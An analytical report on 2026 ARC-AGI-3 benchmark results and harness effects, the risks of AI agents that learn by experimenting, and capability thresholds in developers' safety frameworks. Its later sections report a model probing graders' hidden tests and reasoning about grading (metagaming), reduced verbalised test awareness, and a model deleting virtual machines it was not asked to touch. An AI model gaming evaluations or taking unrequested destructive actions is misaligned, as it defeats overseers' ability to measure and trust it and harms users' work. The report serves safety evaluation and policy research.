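The table shows selected scores on the semi-private games. The March figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), and the dates come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard-harness scores for the last three models.

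| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list does not name the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7% score, but it was presumably the Provider Adapter, since the standard score is much lower.

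In early September, many reports compared Astra's score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement in eight weeks, but about 37 points of the reported jump came from changing the harness.

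The leading models have nearly reached the maximum score with preserved reasoning, but not with the standard harness. A score well below 100% can still be better than most people's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### What the model can remember

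OpenAI looked into Sol's low score because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten commercial video games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the history held no more than about the last 42 frames. In a long game, the result of an early experiment would have been lost unless the model had written it down.

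OpenAI then let Sol keep its reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI does not give separate scores for the two changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

ARC Prize replied that it uses the same settings for every provider to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute was about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features available for Claude. If it had, the test conditions for Sol and Opus 5 in the July comparison were not fully equivalent. Figures in *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) imply that Opus 5 scored about 41% on the public games with the standard harness, close to the 38.3% Sol scored with its memory settings on. Much of Opus 5's apparent lead may therefore have come from how the test handled Sol's memory.

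ARC Prize varied GPT-6 Astra's memory and reasoning separately. It ran the model in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
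| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the score more than tripled between low and maximum effort. When reasoning was preserved, effort made almost no difference, and the model scored higher with no reasoning than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. Extra reasoning may have mostly helped the model reconstruct information it had lost. The maximum-effort run in the standard harness cost about $26,000, compared with $50,000 for the run with no reasoning, presumably because a confused player takes many more turns.

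In the top row, the model was set to do no private reasoning, so it should have had little or none to preserve, yet its score rose by 61.5 points. If the no-reasoning setting works as its name suggests, most of that gain must have come from keeping and summarising the conversation. The name "reasoning preserved" may therefore overstate the role of private reasoning.

Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little. Without private reasoning, a model may work through more of the problem in its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps. ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

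Reasoning may still matter for learning by experiment despite these results, because scores of 97–100% leave almost no room for more effort to help, and the games are small and deterministic. Effort had a larger effect on *DiG-bench*, a set of text games with hidden rules. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra, with a basic harness, won 11 of the 21 public games at medium effort, 16 at high effort and 19 at maximum. In ACED's repair tasks, too, supplying the full history helped Astra but left its success rate far below 100%.

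### Writing the rules down

An agent that keeps everything it has seen still has to build a world model from it. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded objects, coordinates, rules and plans in its own shorthand. In one game about extending and retracting coloured parts, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", using 8 and 10 for colours. Other models had done similar things, but Astra's notes were more precise and compact.

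When Astra could also run code, it wrote a small software library for some games. For the maze game tu93, it wrote a route-finder, then programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. It did this in a harness called PRO-LONG, which, according to Faisal, gives a model the complete record of a game and lets it search that record with code.

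Schema makes this way of working part of the harness. The agent writes a program that predicts what each action will do, and the harness supports it in three further ways:

- Certification replays every past move through the program and lists any wrong predictions.
- Planning searches for a sequence of actions inside the program, without using up moves in the real game.
- Verification carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

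Zeng and colleagues' results and OpenAI's figures together show how much one model's score can depend on its harness. All the scores below are for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the 25 public games.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, July | 13.3% |
| Reasoning retained and history summarised | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding software | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

Codex uses the same two memory settings and also lets the model keep files and run programs. Those tools probably explain the gain in the third row, although two different teams ran these tests. No step involved a larger model or more training. Switching from their maker's coding software to Schema also raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 by about 40 points each, to 86.1% and 99.2%.

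Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They ran these tests with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most actions.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without certification | 62.3% |
| Without planning | 59.2% |
| Rules written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| Without verification | 52.4% |

Every part seems to help, but the evidence that verification matters more than planning is weak. The average covers ten games, so failing one completely can lower it by up to ten points.

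The game logs make each part's role clearer. In one level of ls20, the agent without planning had a good world model, a program that correctly predicted all 252 earlier moves. But it lacked an efficient way to use the model and took 233 actions to finish the level, compared with 65 for the complete version. In an earlier level, the agent without verification assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. When one was not, its prediction failed, but it continued with its plan for another 42 actions and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of that version's actions came after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

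An agent's program can also fit all its data and still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a box that stops at a wall. If every wall so far has been in column 7, "boxes stop at walls" and "boxes stop at column 7" fit the evidence equally well. Replaying old moves can't show which is right, so the agent needs an experiment with a wall somewhere else. MEMENTO 3 therefore keeps a written rulebook alongside the program, and an extended version keeps several rival models and uses them to guide exploration. Even the single-model version scored 100% on the public games, using 44% as many actions as people did.

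All of these results are on the public games, where several other harnesses had already reached 99–100% by July, according to ARC Prize. Zeng and colleagues' original 99% also came from a more generous procedure than their later results, because they used a stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80, then kept the better score.

Other tests make it less likely that Schema's advantage is just a good fit to those games. On DiG-bench, Schema raised Astra's wins at medium effort from 11 to 19 and reduced the lives lost to wrong guesses from 96 to 34. At maximum effort, wins rose only from 19 to 21, so more reasoning can partly make up for a simpler harness. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, Astra with Schema learned that players slide across ice until something stops them. About 25,000 actions later, after at least 20 rounds of summarising its history, it used that rule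 to plan a 38-step route through a new ice maze, and all its predictions along the route were correct.

The ARC Prize competition tests entries on games that entrants could not study. Entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so they can't use the leading commercial models. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in June with a small open-source model that played each game by writing and running Python. Faisal reports that by December the team had won the whole ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%.

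*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-source model with 176 billion parameters, on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent tested its hypotheses in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices, including how to compress the model and train it on records of earlier play.

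Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models already have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use it. That is reasonable if "ability" means what a model can do with help. But checking theories against all past evidence and stopping when surprised are important parts of experimenting well, and Schema's designers chose these steps for the agent. Without that help, Opus 4.8 often left them out. Astra checked its own predictions in tu93 without a harness that required it, which suggests that models are acquiring some of this skill themselves.

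### Is the jump a product of the scoring?

A steady improvement can look sudden if the scoring exaggerates it. ARC-AGI-3 scores a level by dividing the number of actions a human needs by the number the agent needs, then squaring the result, so an agent that needs four times as many actions as a person scores 6%. Halving its actions raises the score to 25%, and halving them again raises it to 100%.

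Brute-force play scores poorly under this rule. In a podcast by Scarfe, a member of Tufa Labs explains that his program won an early preview of the contest by searching through actions that changed the screen, but did far worse once the organisers began to score efficiency.

However, the leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so inefficiency does not seem to be what held them back. ARC Prize found that Astra at maximum effort, with reasoning preserved, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 52% fewer actions per level on average. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Fable 5 in its maker's coding software won 14 of the 25 games (56%) and scored 58.7%. If extra actions had been its main problem, its score would have been far below its share of wins.

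The extra weight on later levels probably matters more, because an agent has to finish each level to reach the next. Suppose that a game has six levels, and that an agent passes each level it reaches with probability p, always matching the human baseline. Its expected score is

E = (p + 2p² + 3p³ + 4p⁴ + 5p⁵ + 6p⁶) / 21

The table uses this formula to work out what value of p would produce some of the actual scores in the standard harness.

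| Model | Actual score | Chance of passing each level |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, March | 0.5% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 95% |

On this simple model, the biggest improvement came between March and early July, when the score rose by only seven points. The sharp rise that followed would mostly mean that agents already able to pass many levels became more reliable.

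Real games don't fit the formula very well, because some are harder than others. In Zeng and colleagues' tests with the basic harness, one model won six of the 25 public games, though no model scored above 20.2%. The formula would predict about two complete wins at that score. Models tended to either understand a whole game or make almost no progress in it, which suggests something closer to a real threshold within each game. The overall score would still rise gradually if models crossed that threshold in different games at different times.

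The evidence therefore supports the claim that the ability improved quickly, but not that it appeared at a single moment. Between March and September, the models improved, the scoring made their early progress hard to see, and a change of harness accounted for the last 37 points.

### Does it rise with general ability?

If skill at experimenting simply followed general ability, other tests would have given warning of this improvement. Researchers study general ability in models with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares two extreme possibilities. In one, every benchmark measures a separate ability, and a model's score in mathematics is no guide to its score in coding. In the other, a single general factor explains everything the tests have in common:

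yᵢⱼ = λⱼ gᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is model i's score on test j, gᵢ is the model's general ability, λⱼ (the "loading") is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and εᵢⱼ is the part of the score that general ability doesn't explain. If scores are on a common scale and two tests both have loadings of 0.76, the equation predicts that their scores will have a correlation of 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58.

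Recent analyses are much closer to the second possibility. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, and finds that one factor explains 75% of the variation in scores, with every benchmark loading above 0.76 on it. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first component accounts for 79.4% of the variation among frontier models. The figure is 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), but that analysis covers only 19 models and five benchmarks.

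Models can have other abilities that vary separately from a strong general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single number predicts most benchmark scores well, but cites a 2025 analysis by Burnham that found a second component. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because it described models that were good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often were.

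The general factor may also partly reflect when models were built and how much was spent on them. Newer models have usually had more computation, better data and more training of every kind, so their scores could rise together even if the skills were separate. In the same way, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children of different ages because both increase as children grow up. Comparing models of similar age and cost would be a better test.

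None of these analyses appears to include a test in which an agent has to discover rules by acting. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* used only fixed sets of questions for its main result. The general factor is therefore evidence that many familiar tests measure overlapping abilities, but it is little evidence of whether ARC-AGI-3 measures them too.

ARC Prize lists 19 entries from July to November 2026 with scores on both ARC-AGI-3 and ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made of static puzzles. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. The comparison is rough, but models that were better at working out rules from given examples were generally also better at discovering rules through play.

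However, the static test was a poor guide to how well a particular model would do. Three of the models had almost equal scores on ARC-AGI-2 but very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (static) | ARC-AGI-3 (interactive) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |

OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose by 2.5 points between July and September, while its score on the interactive games rose by 55. This gap may not mean that the two abilities develop at different times, because the ARC-AGI-2 score was close to its maximum by July and could not have risen much further. *ARC-AGI-3* also argues that developers had probably trained their models on many similar static puzzles, which would inflate the models' scores on such puzzles. Some of the difference between models came from memory settings.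 Sol would probably have scored much closer to Opus 5 if it had kept its reasoning.

The main opposing evidence is that CausalGame's rankings were only weakly related to those on other benchmarks, but CausalGame separated models poorly. Changing only the harness reordered the leading models in ACED. An interactive test can therefore correlate weakly with a static one because the harness suits some models better than others, even if the models' abilities are similar.

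*AGC-Bench* (2026), a study of creativity in 83 models, suggests how to investigate this properly. It finds a common factor in the models' creativity scores across six domains. The scores remain correlated across domains after the study removes the part of each that a reasoning test can predict, which it takes as evidence that creativity is more than reasoning.

Researchers could apply the same method to ARC-AGI-3, DiG-bench, AutumnBench and ACED. If models that did better than expected on one benchmark tended to do so on the others, the benchmarks would probably measure something in common that static tests miss. Controlling for a single reasoning test would not be enough, because the test measures general ability imperfectly and would leave some of it in the scores. Researchers would need a broad set of static tests, the same memory settings for every model, and enough models of similar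 age to separate skill at experimenting from general progress.

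## Risks that depend on an agent's ability to experiment

An agent that can work out an unfamiliar system by experimenting on it would be dangerous only if it also had access to a system that matters, and was given a harmful instruction, had a bad goal or made a mistake. But the ability could undermine tests of what the agent can do, help it recover knowledge that developers left out of its training, and let it find out how they judge it. The experiments themselves can also cause damage.

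### Systems that no test covered

Developers estimate a model's risk by giving it sample tasks. This works reasonably well for knowledge, because a model that fails most questions about a subject probably knows little about it. An agent that learns by experiment may know just as little at first but learn more as it works. A short test measures only what the agent knows at the start, so it can miss the harm the agent could do with what it could find out in a week.

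OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the risks of that model family, describes seven evaluations of biological and chemical capability that the company ran in addition to commissioning outside tests. As described, none of the seven gave the model results from experiments it had chosen. Four asked about laboratory work, such as what had gone wrong in a failed procedure. On 156 questions based on unpublished procedures, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%, above the 80th percentile for human experts (36.4%). The other three tested biological design. In one, the model saw measurements of 5,000 protein variants and predicted the results for 1,000 others.

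OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because longer runs or different software might reveal more capability. Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3 support this warning, since they rose sharply with a better harness and no further training.

However, tests of hacking ability already require an agent to probe a target and react to what it finds, so they partly measure skill at experimenting. In OpenAI's tests, Sol found vulnerabilities but could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself. Skill at experimenting may also add little in some systems. In ACED, a simple search script repaired about as many systems as the best agent, so a person with ordinary software could have done the same. Tests seem most likely to understate what an agent can do when they consist of questions but the real task allows many attempts.

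### Knowledge that developers left out

Some developers remove dangerous material from a model's training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of this knowledge but about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects.

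O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by suppressing medical knowledge during the original training. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

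These figures show how hard it is to teach a filtered model from text, but an agent may not need to retain the knowledge permanently. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant summary in the question, the filtered models could use it to answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that models can acquire missing capabilities through tools such as online search. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool, so the model would add little. An experiment, however, could supply an answer that nobody can look up.

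Filters also miss some unwanted text. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), developers struggle to label training data accurately at large scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, and that early language models sometimes picked up knowledge, such as basic French, that seemed absent from their data. An agent that has learned a few such fragments has fewer explanations to test.

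An agent can relearn how a chemical reaction or a program behaves by testing it, but no experiment can recover the contents of a secret report. O'Brien and colleagues did not let their filtered models run experiments, and models that small would probably have made little use of them. The best available evidence comes from laboratories where unfiltered models improved a procedure over repeated rounds.

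### What repeated laboratory rounds achieved

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project in which GPT-5 tried to improve a routine method of copying DNA. The model proposed changes, and scientists carried them out and returned the results. The final version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original from the same amount of starting material.

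Most of that gain came from a single round of proposals, not from repeated experiments. The method had two stages. GPT-5 had five rounds to improve the first, and the best of its 44 proposals made that stage 2.6 times as efficient. For the second stage, it made 13 proposals in one round, and the best gave a 36-fold improvement. The researchers first measured each proposal only once. When they retested the eight best proposals for the first stage, many of the gains shrank, as one would expect after picking the highest of many noisy results.

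OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a larger project, in which GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was a cheaper recipe for making a protein without living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the system tested 29,527 recipes over six rounds in six months. The cost fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the best published figure.

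This does not show how much the model learned from its own results, because the researchers changed other things along the way. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best recipe. They had also improved two of the main materials.

But before GPT-5 had that paper, it suggested several ingredients that were critical to the paper's savings. This raises a mild concern about data filtering, since a model may be able to work out part of a missing result from related knowledge. However, nobody had filtered GPT-5's training data to prevent this, and its suggestions seem to have come more from knowledge of biochemistry than from its experiments.

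Work that Google published in October 2026 provides a clearer example of learning from a result. According to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, an AI system identified what seemed to be a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. This is only one case, and human scientists still reviewed the designs and supervised the robots.

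More knowledgeable models may need fewer experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that models had designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding on five targets. If a filter left such general skill intact, a model might still be able to make good first guesses.

### How far slow experiments limit this

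The time an experiment takes matters most when each test depends on the last. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely explanations and each test has two possible results. Finding the right explanation takes about 10 bits of information, which requires at least 10 tests. If one result in ten is wrong, each test provides at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises to about 19 tests on average. An agent could run 19 tests on a fast computer program in seconds. The same number would take 38 days with two-day laboratory cycles and nearly five years with three-month trials.

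Running many tests at once, as Ginkgo's laboratory did, reduces the wait, but tests in the same batch can't build on one another's results. Biological results are also often hard to interpret. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking an answer costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) adds that contamination, mixed-up samples and unnoticed failures can mislead an agent.

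An experimental result may not carry over to other cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that when the researchers tried to make 12 other proteins, a common detection method found only six. People also had to prepare the materials and improve the procedures. An agent trying to recover forbidden biological knowledge would need equipment, supplies and probably human help, which other people can control or notice.

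Software offers much less protection of this kind. An agent can often copy a program and try thousands of inputs without anyone noticing. Filtering therefore probably delays an agent longer in biology than in hacking. However, the studies of filtering measured resistance to further training, not to learning through experiments.

### Investigating the test

An agent can also treat its own evaluation as an unfamiliar system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents involved in a security incident at OpenAI seemed interested mainly in how they were scored.

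OpenAI calls reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring "metagaming". It measured this by having another model read the reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote before answering. Sol did more of it than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, especially on impossible coding tasks. During training, the rate varied widely but seemed to rise slightly overall. In one example from OpenAI's alignment research, a model reasoned about which answer would earn the best grade. In another, the model's reasoning mentioned both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", so it is hard to tell whether it was treating the situation as a test or as training.

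Such reasoning can make a model look better or worse in a test than it really is. The model may behave well only because it expects a grader to reward it, or behave carelessly because it thinks nothing in the test is real. OpenAI suggests treating evaluations where metagaming is visible much like evaluations whose questions the model saw in training.

Sol experimented on graders as well as reasoning about them. In METR's evaluation, Sol sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR was trying to estimate how long a software task Sol could complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure a reliable measure of the model's capabilities.

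More realistic tests may reduce metagaming. OpenAI saw almost none when it replayed real conversations and coding sessions with Sol in place of the original model. For the coding sessions, another model simulated the results of Sol's actions. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick out the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Sol was comparing finished records. An agent inside the simulation could choose actions to check whether the software responded as a real system would, which could reveal a difference that the records did not show, as with systems A and B at the start.

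Researchers can't easily tell how much agents reason about tests without saying so. According to Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that Sol might have been less aware of the tests, or its awareness might have been less visible. The lower rate is consistent with OpenAI's finding of more metagaming, because a model can reason about its grade without mentioning that it is in an alignment test.

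For now, models seem to have little control over what their written reasoning reveals. When OpenAI told Sol to follow rules about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Sol succeeded in only 1.3% of cases where the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, though this was higher than GPT-5.5's 0.4%. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, and said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour. A model may also be interested in scoring without planning to deceive anyone. Training rewards high scores, so the model may simply have learned that it helps to know how a task is marked.

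### Side effects on live systems

An agent with a harmless goal can still do damage while finding out how something works. Suppose it is checking whether any program still depends on an old server, and it assigns this a probability of 50%. Switching the server off would settle the question, providing 1 bit of information. The agent could instead read the connection logs, which would show a dependence nine times out of ten if there was one. This would provide 0.76 bits without interrupting anything. An agent that chose actions only by expected information gain would switch off the server.

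Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the problem of safe exploration. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that should try out different ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. A common approach is to limit the expected cost of the learner's actions. Applied to choosing an experiment, the rule would be:

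maximise EIG(a), subject to E[C(a)] ≤ d

Here C(a) is the damage that test a might do, and d is the highest expected damage that the designers will accept. If d is low enough, the agent would read the logs. But the agent must estimate the damage before it acts, and it may be experimenting because it doesn't yet know what its actions do. People can supply some of this knowledge in advance, for example by telling the agent which servers it must never touch.

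Small risks also add up. If each test has a 0.1% chance of causing serious damage, an agent that runs 1,000 independent tests has a 63% chance of causing it at least once. A limit on each test is therefore not enough when an agent runs many. Interactive benchmarks don't measure this risk well. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent that makes a disastrous move loses some actions or a level, while AutumnBench lets it reset the world at any time during exploration. An agent could do well on either and still be reckless with a system that can't be reset.

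Agents already cause damage on live systems. OpenAI reports that a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol couldn't find them, so it substituted three others without asking, stopped programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. In simulations of its internal coding work, OpenAI found that Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In a separate test, Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwriting a user's work.

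When Sol deleted the wrong machines, it was acting on an assumption it had not checked, not running an experiment. OpenAI attributes such behaviour mostly to overeagerness and to treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. These cases show that agents can be careless on live systems, but not that agents that are better at experimenting will be more careless. An agent that was good at learning by experiment might have noticed that its assumption was untested.

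Metagaming could make side effects worse. A model trained in disposable environments may mistake a real system for one of them and take less care to avoid damage. OpenAI suggests this as a possible explanation for careless behaviour, but does not show that it caused the deletions.

### Benefits that pull the other way

The same skill could help agents avoid damage. In Google's laboratory, software keeps a digital copy of the workbench and checks each command for problems such as collisions or unsuitable containers before the robot moves. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reports that the project found proteins that bind strongly to cancer targets. Ginkgo's system also rejected experiments that its robots could not carry out. Human designers wrote these checks, but an agent that understands what its actions do has a better chance of predicting problems that no check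 covers.

Faster science is the more obvious benefit. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden where an AI system studies yeast. The system proposes questions, recommends experiments and revises its ideas when the results come back. Ross King, who leads the work, expects such laboratories to investigate living systems much faster than people can today, with scientists still responsible for setting priorities and for ethical oversight. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes an American system that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. That system can correct itself but still needs an expert's help.

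Preventing agents from experimenting would lose these benefits and could make some agents less safe. An agent that is unsure what a command does can try it on a copy of the system first, but one that can't experiment has to guess or ask. Testing on a copy works only if the copy behaves like the original, so a person may still need to approve the first attempt on the real system.

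## Whether experimenting should have its own threshold

If experimenting had its own threshold, a developer whose agent reached it would have to reassess the risk or add safeguards before giving the agent more freedom. The threshold would not ban experimenting. Companies set most capability thresholds themselves, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

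### The nearest existing thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one is for automated research. None mentions learning by experiment, but an agent would probably need that skill to reach at least two of them. The higher weapons threshold covers AI that could replace rare specialists in developing a new weapon, including checking that it works. The research threshold covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

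For now, Anthropic assesses the research threshold only for AI research. The threshold is reached if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to automation. In Anthropic's example, computation triples and algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, a year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain.

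Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports. The company relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

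The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also lists "research categories", which could pose severe risks but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. Two of these, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation, are close to learning by experiment. For example, an agent that copied itself onto an unfamiliar computer network would have to find out how the network worked. But OpenAI treats these categories as topics for further study and has not set thresholds for them that would require safeguards.

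Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", which in the September 2025 version covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment. Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some domains from 17 April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2025, updated announcement). These trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

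The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) comes closest to naming the ability. It lists "adaptively learning new tasks" among the capabilities that developers should consider as possible sources of large-scale risk. This capability is broader than learning by experiment, because an agent can also learn a task from instructions or examples. The code does not set a level at which this capability would require safeguards.

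### What a separate threshold could add

Developers often recognise a dangerous capability late. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had noticed a significant acceleration in its own development only afterwards. Later in 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, a conclusion it had reached the night before. If agents become good at experimenting before they can break into well-defended systems or run research projects, a test of that skill would give developers more time to prepare.

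The record so far doesn't support this hope. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, it was already treating the model as "High" capability, the level below critical, in both cybersecurity and biology. But Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. No leading model reached 50% on that test until GPT-6 Astra did in September, so a threshold set there would have given a warning nearly two months too late.

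However, Sol did far better on the public games with a better harness, so a more careful test might have revealed the skill in time. An early-warning threshold would therefore be harder to apply than it first appears, because testers would have to put real effort into finding out what a model can do.

The other attraction is that a single test would be relevant to several dangers, from an agent learning what developers filtered out of its training to an agent damaging live systems. But safeguards are usually specific to a danger. Anthropic's weapons thresholds call for filters that block harmful requests, while its research threshold calls for detailed records of AI development and stronger security. No single safeguard would suit an agent that might investigate a virus, a power grid or the system that grades it.

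The most sensible response to an agent reaching the threshold might therefore be more testing. The developer would repeat its tests in each dangerous domain, this time giving the agent longer and letting it run experiments. Anthropic's policy leaves room for something like this by accepting that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible. DeepMind's tracked levels are another precedent. Both are steps toward a particular danger, though, whereas skill at experimenting could lead to many dangers or none.

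A new kind of test would also be useful because existing tests are becoming less informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. METR has a similar problem with its "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR (2026) finds that as its tasks saturate, its estimates depend more on the method of analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

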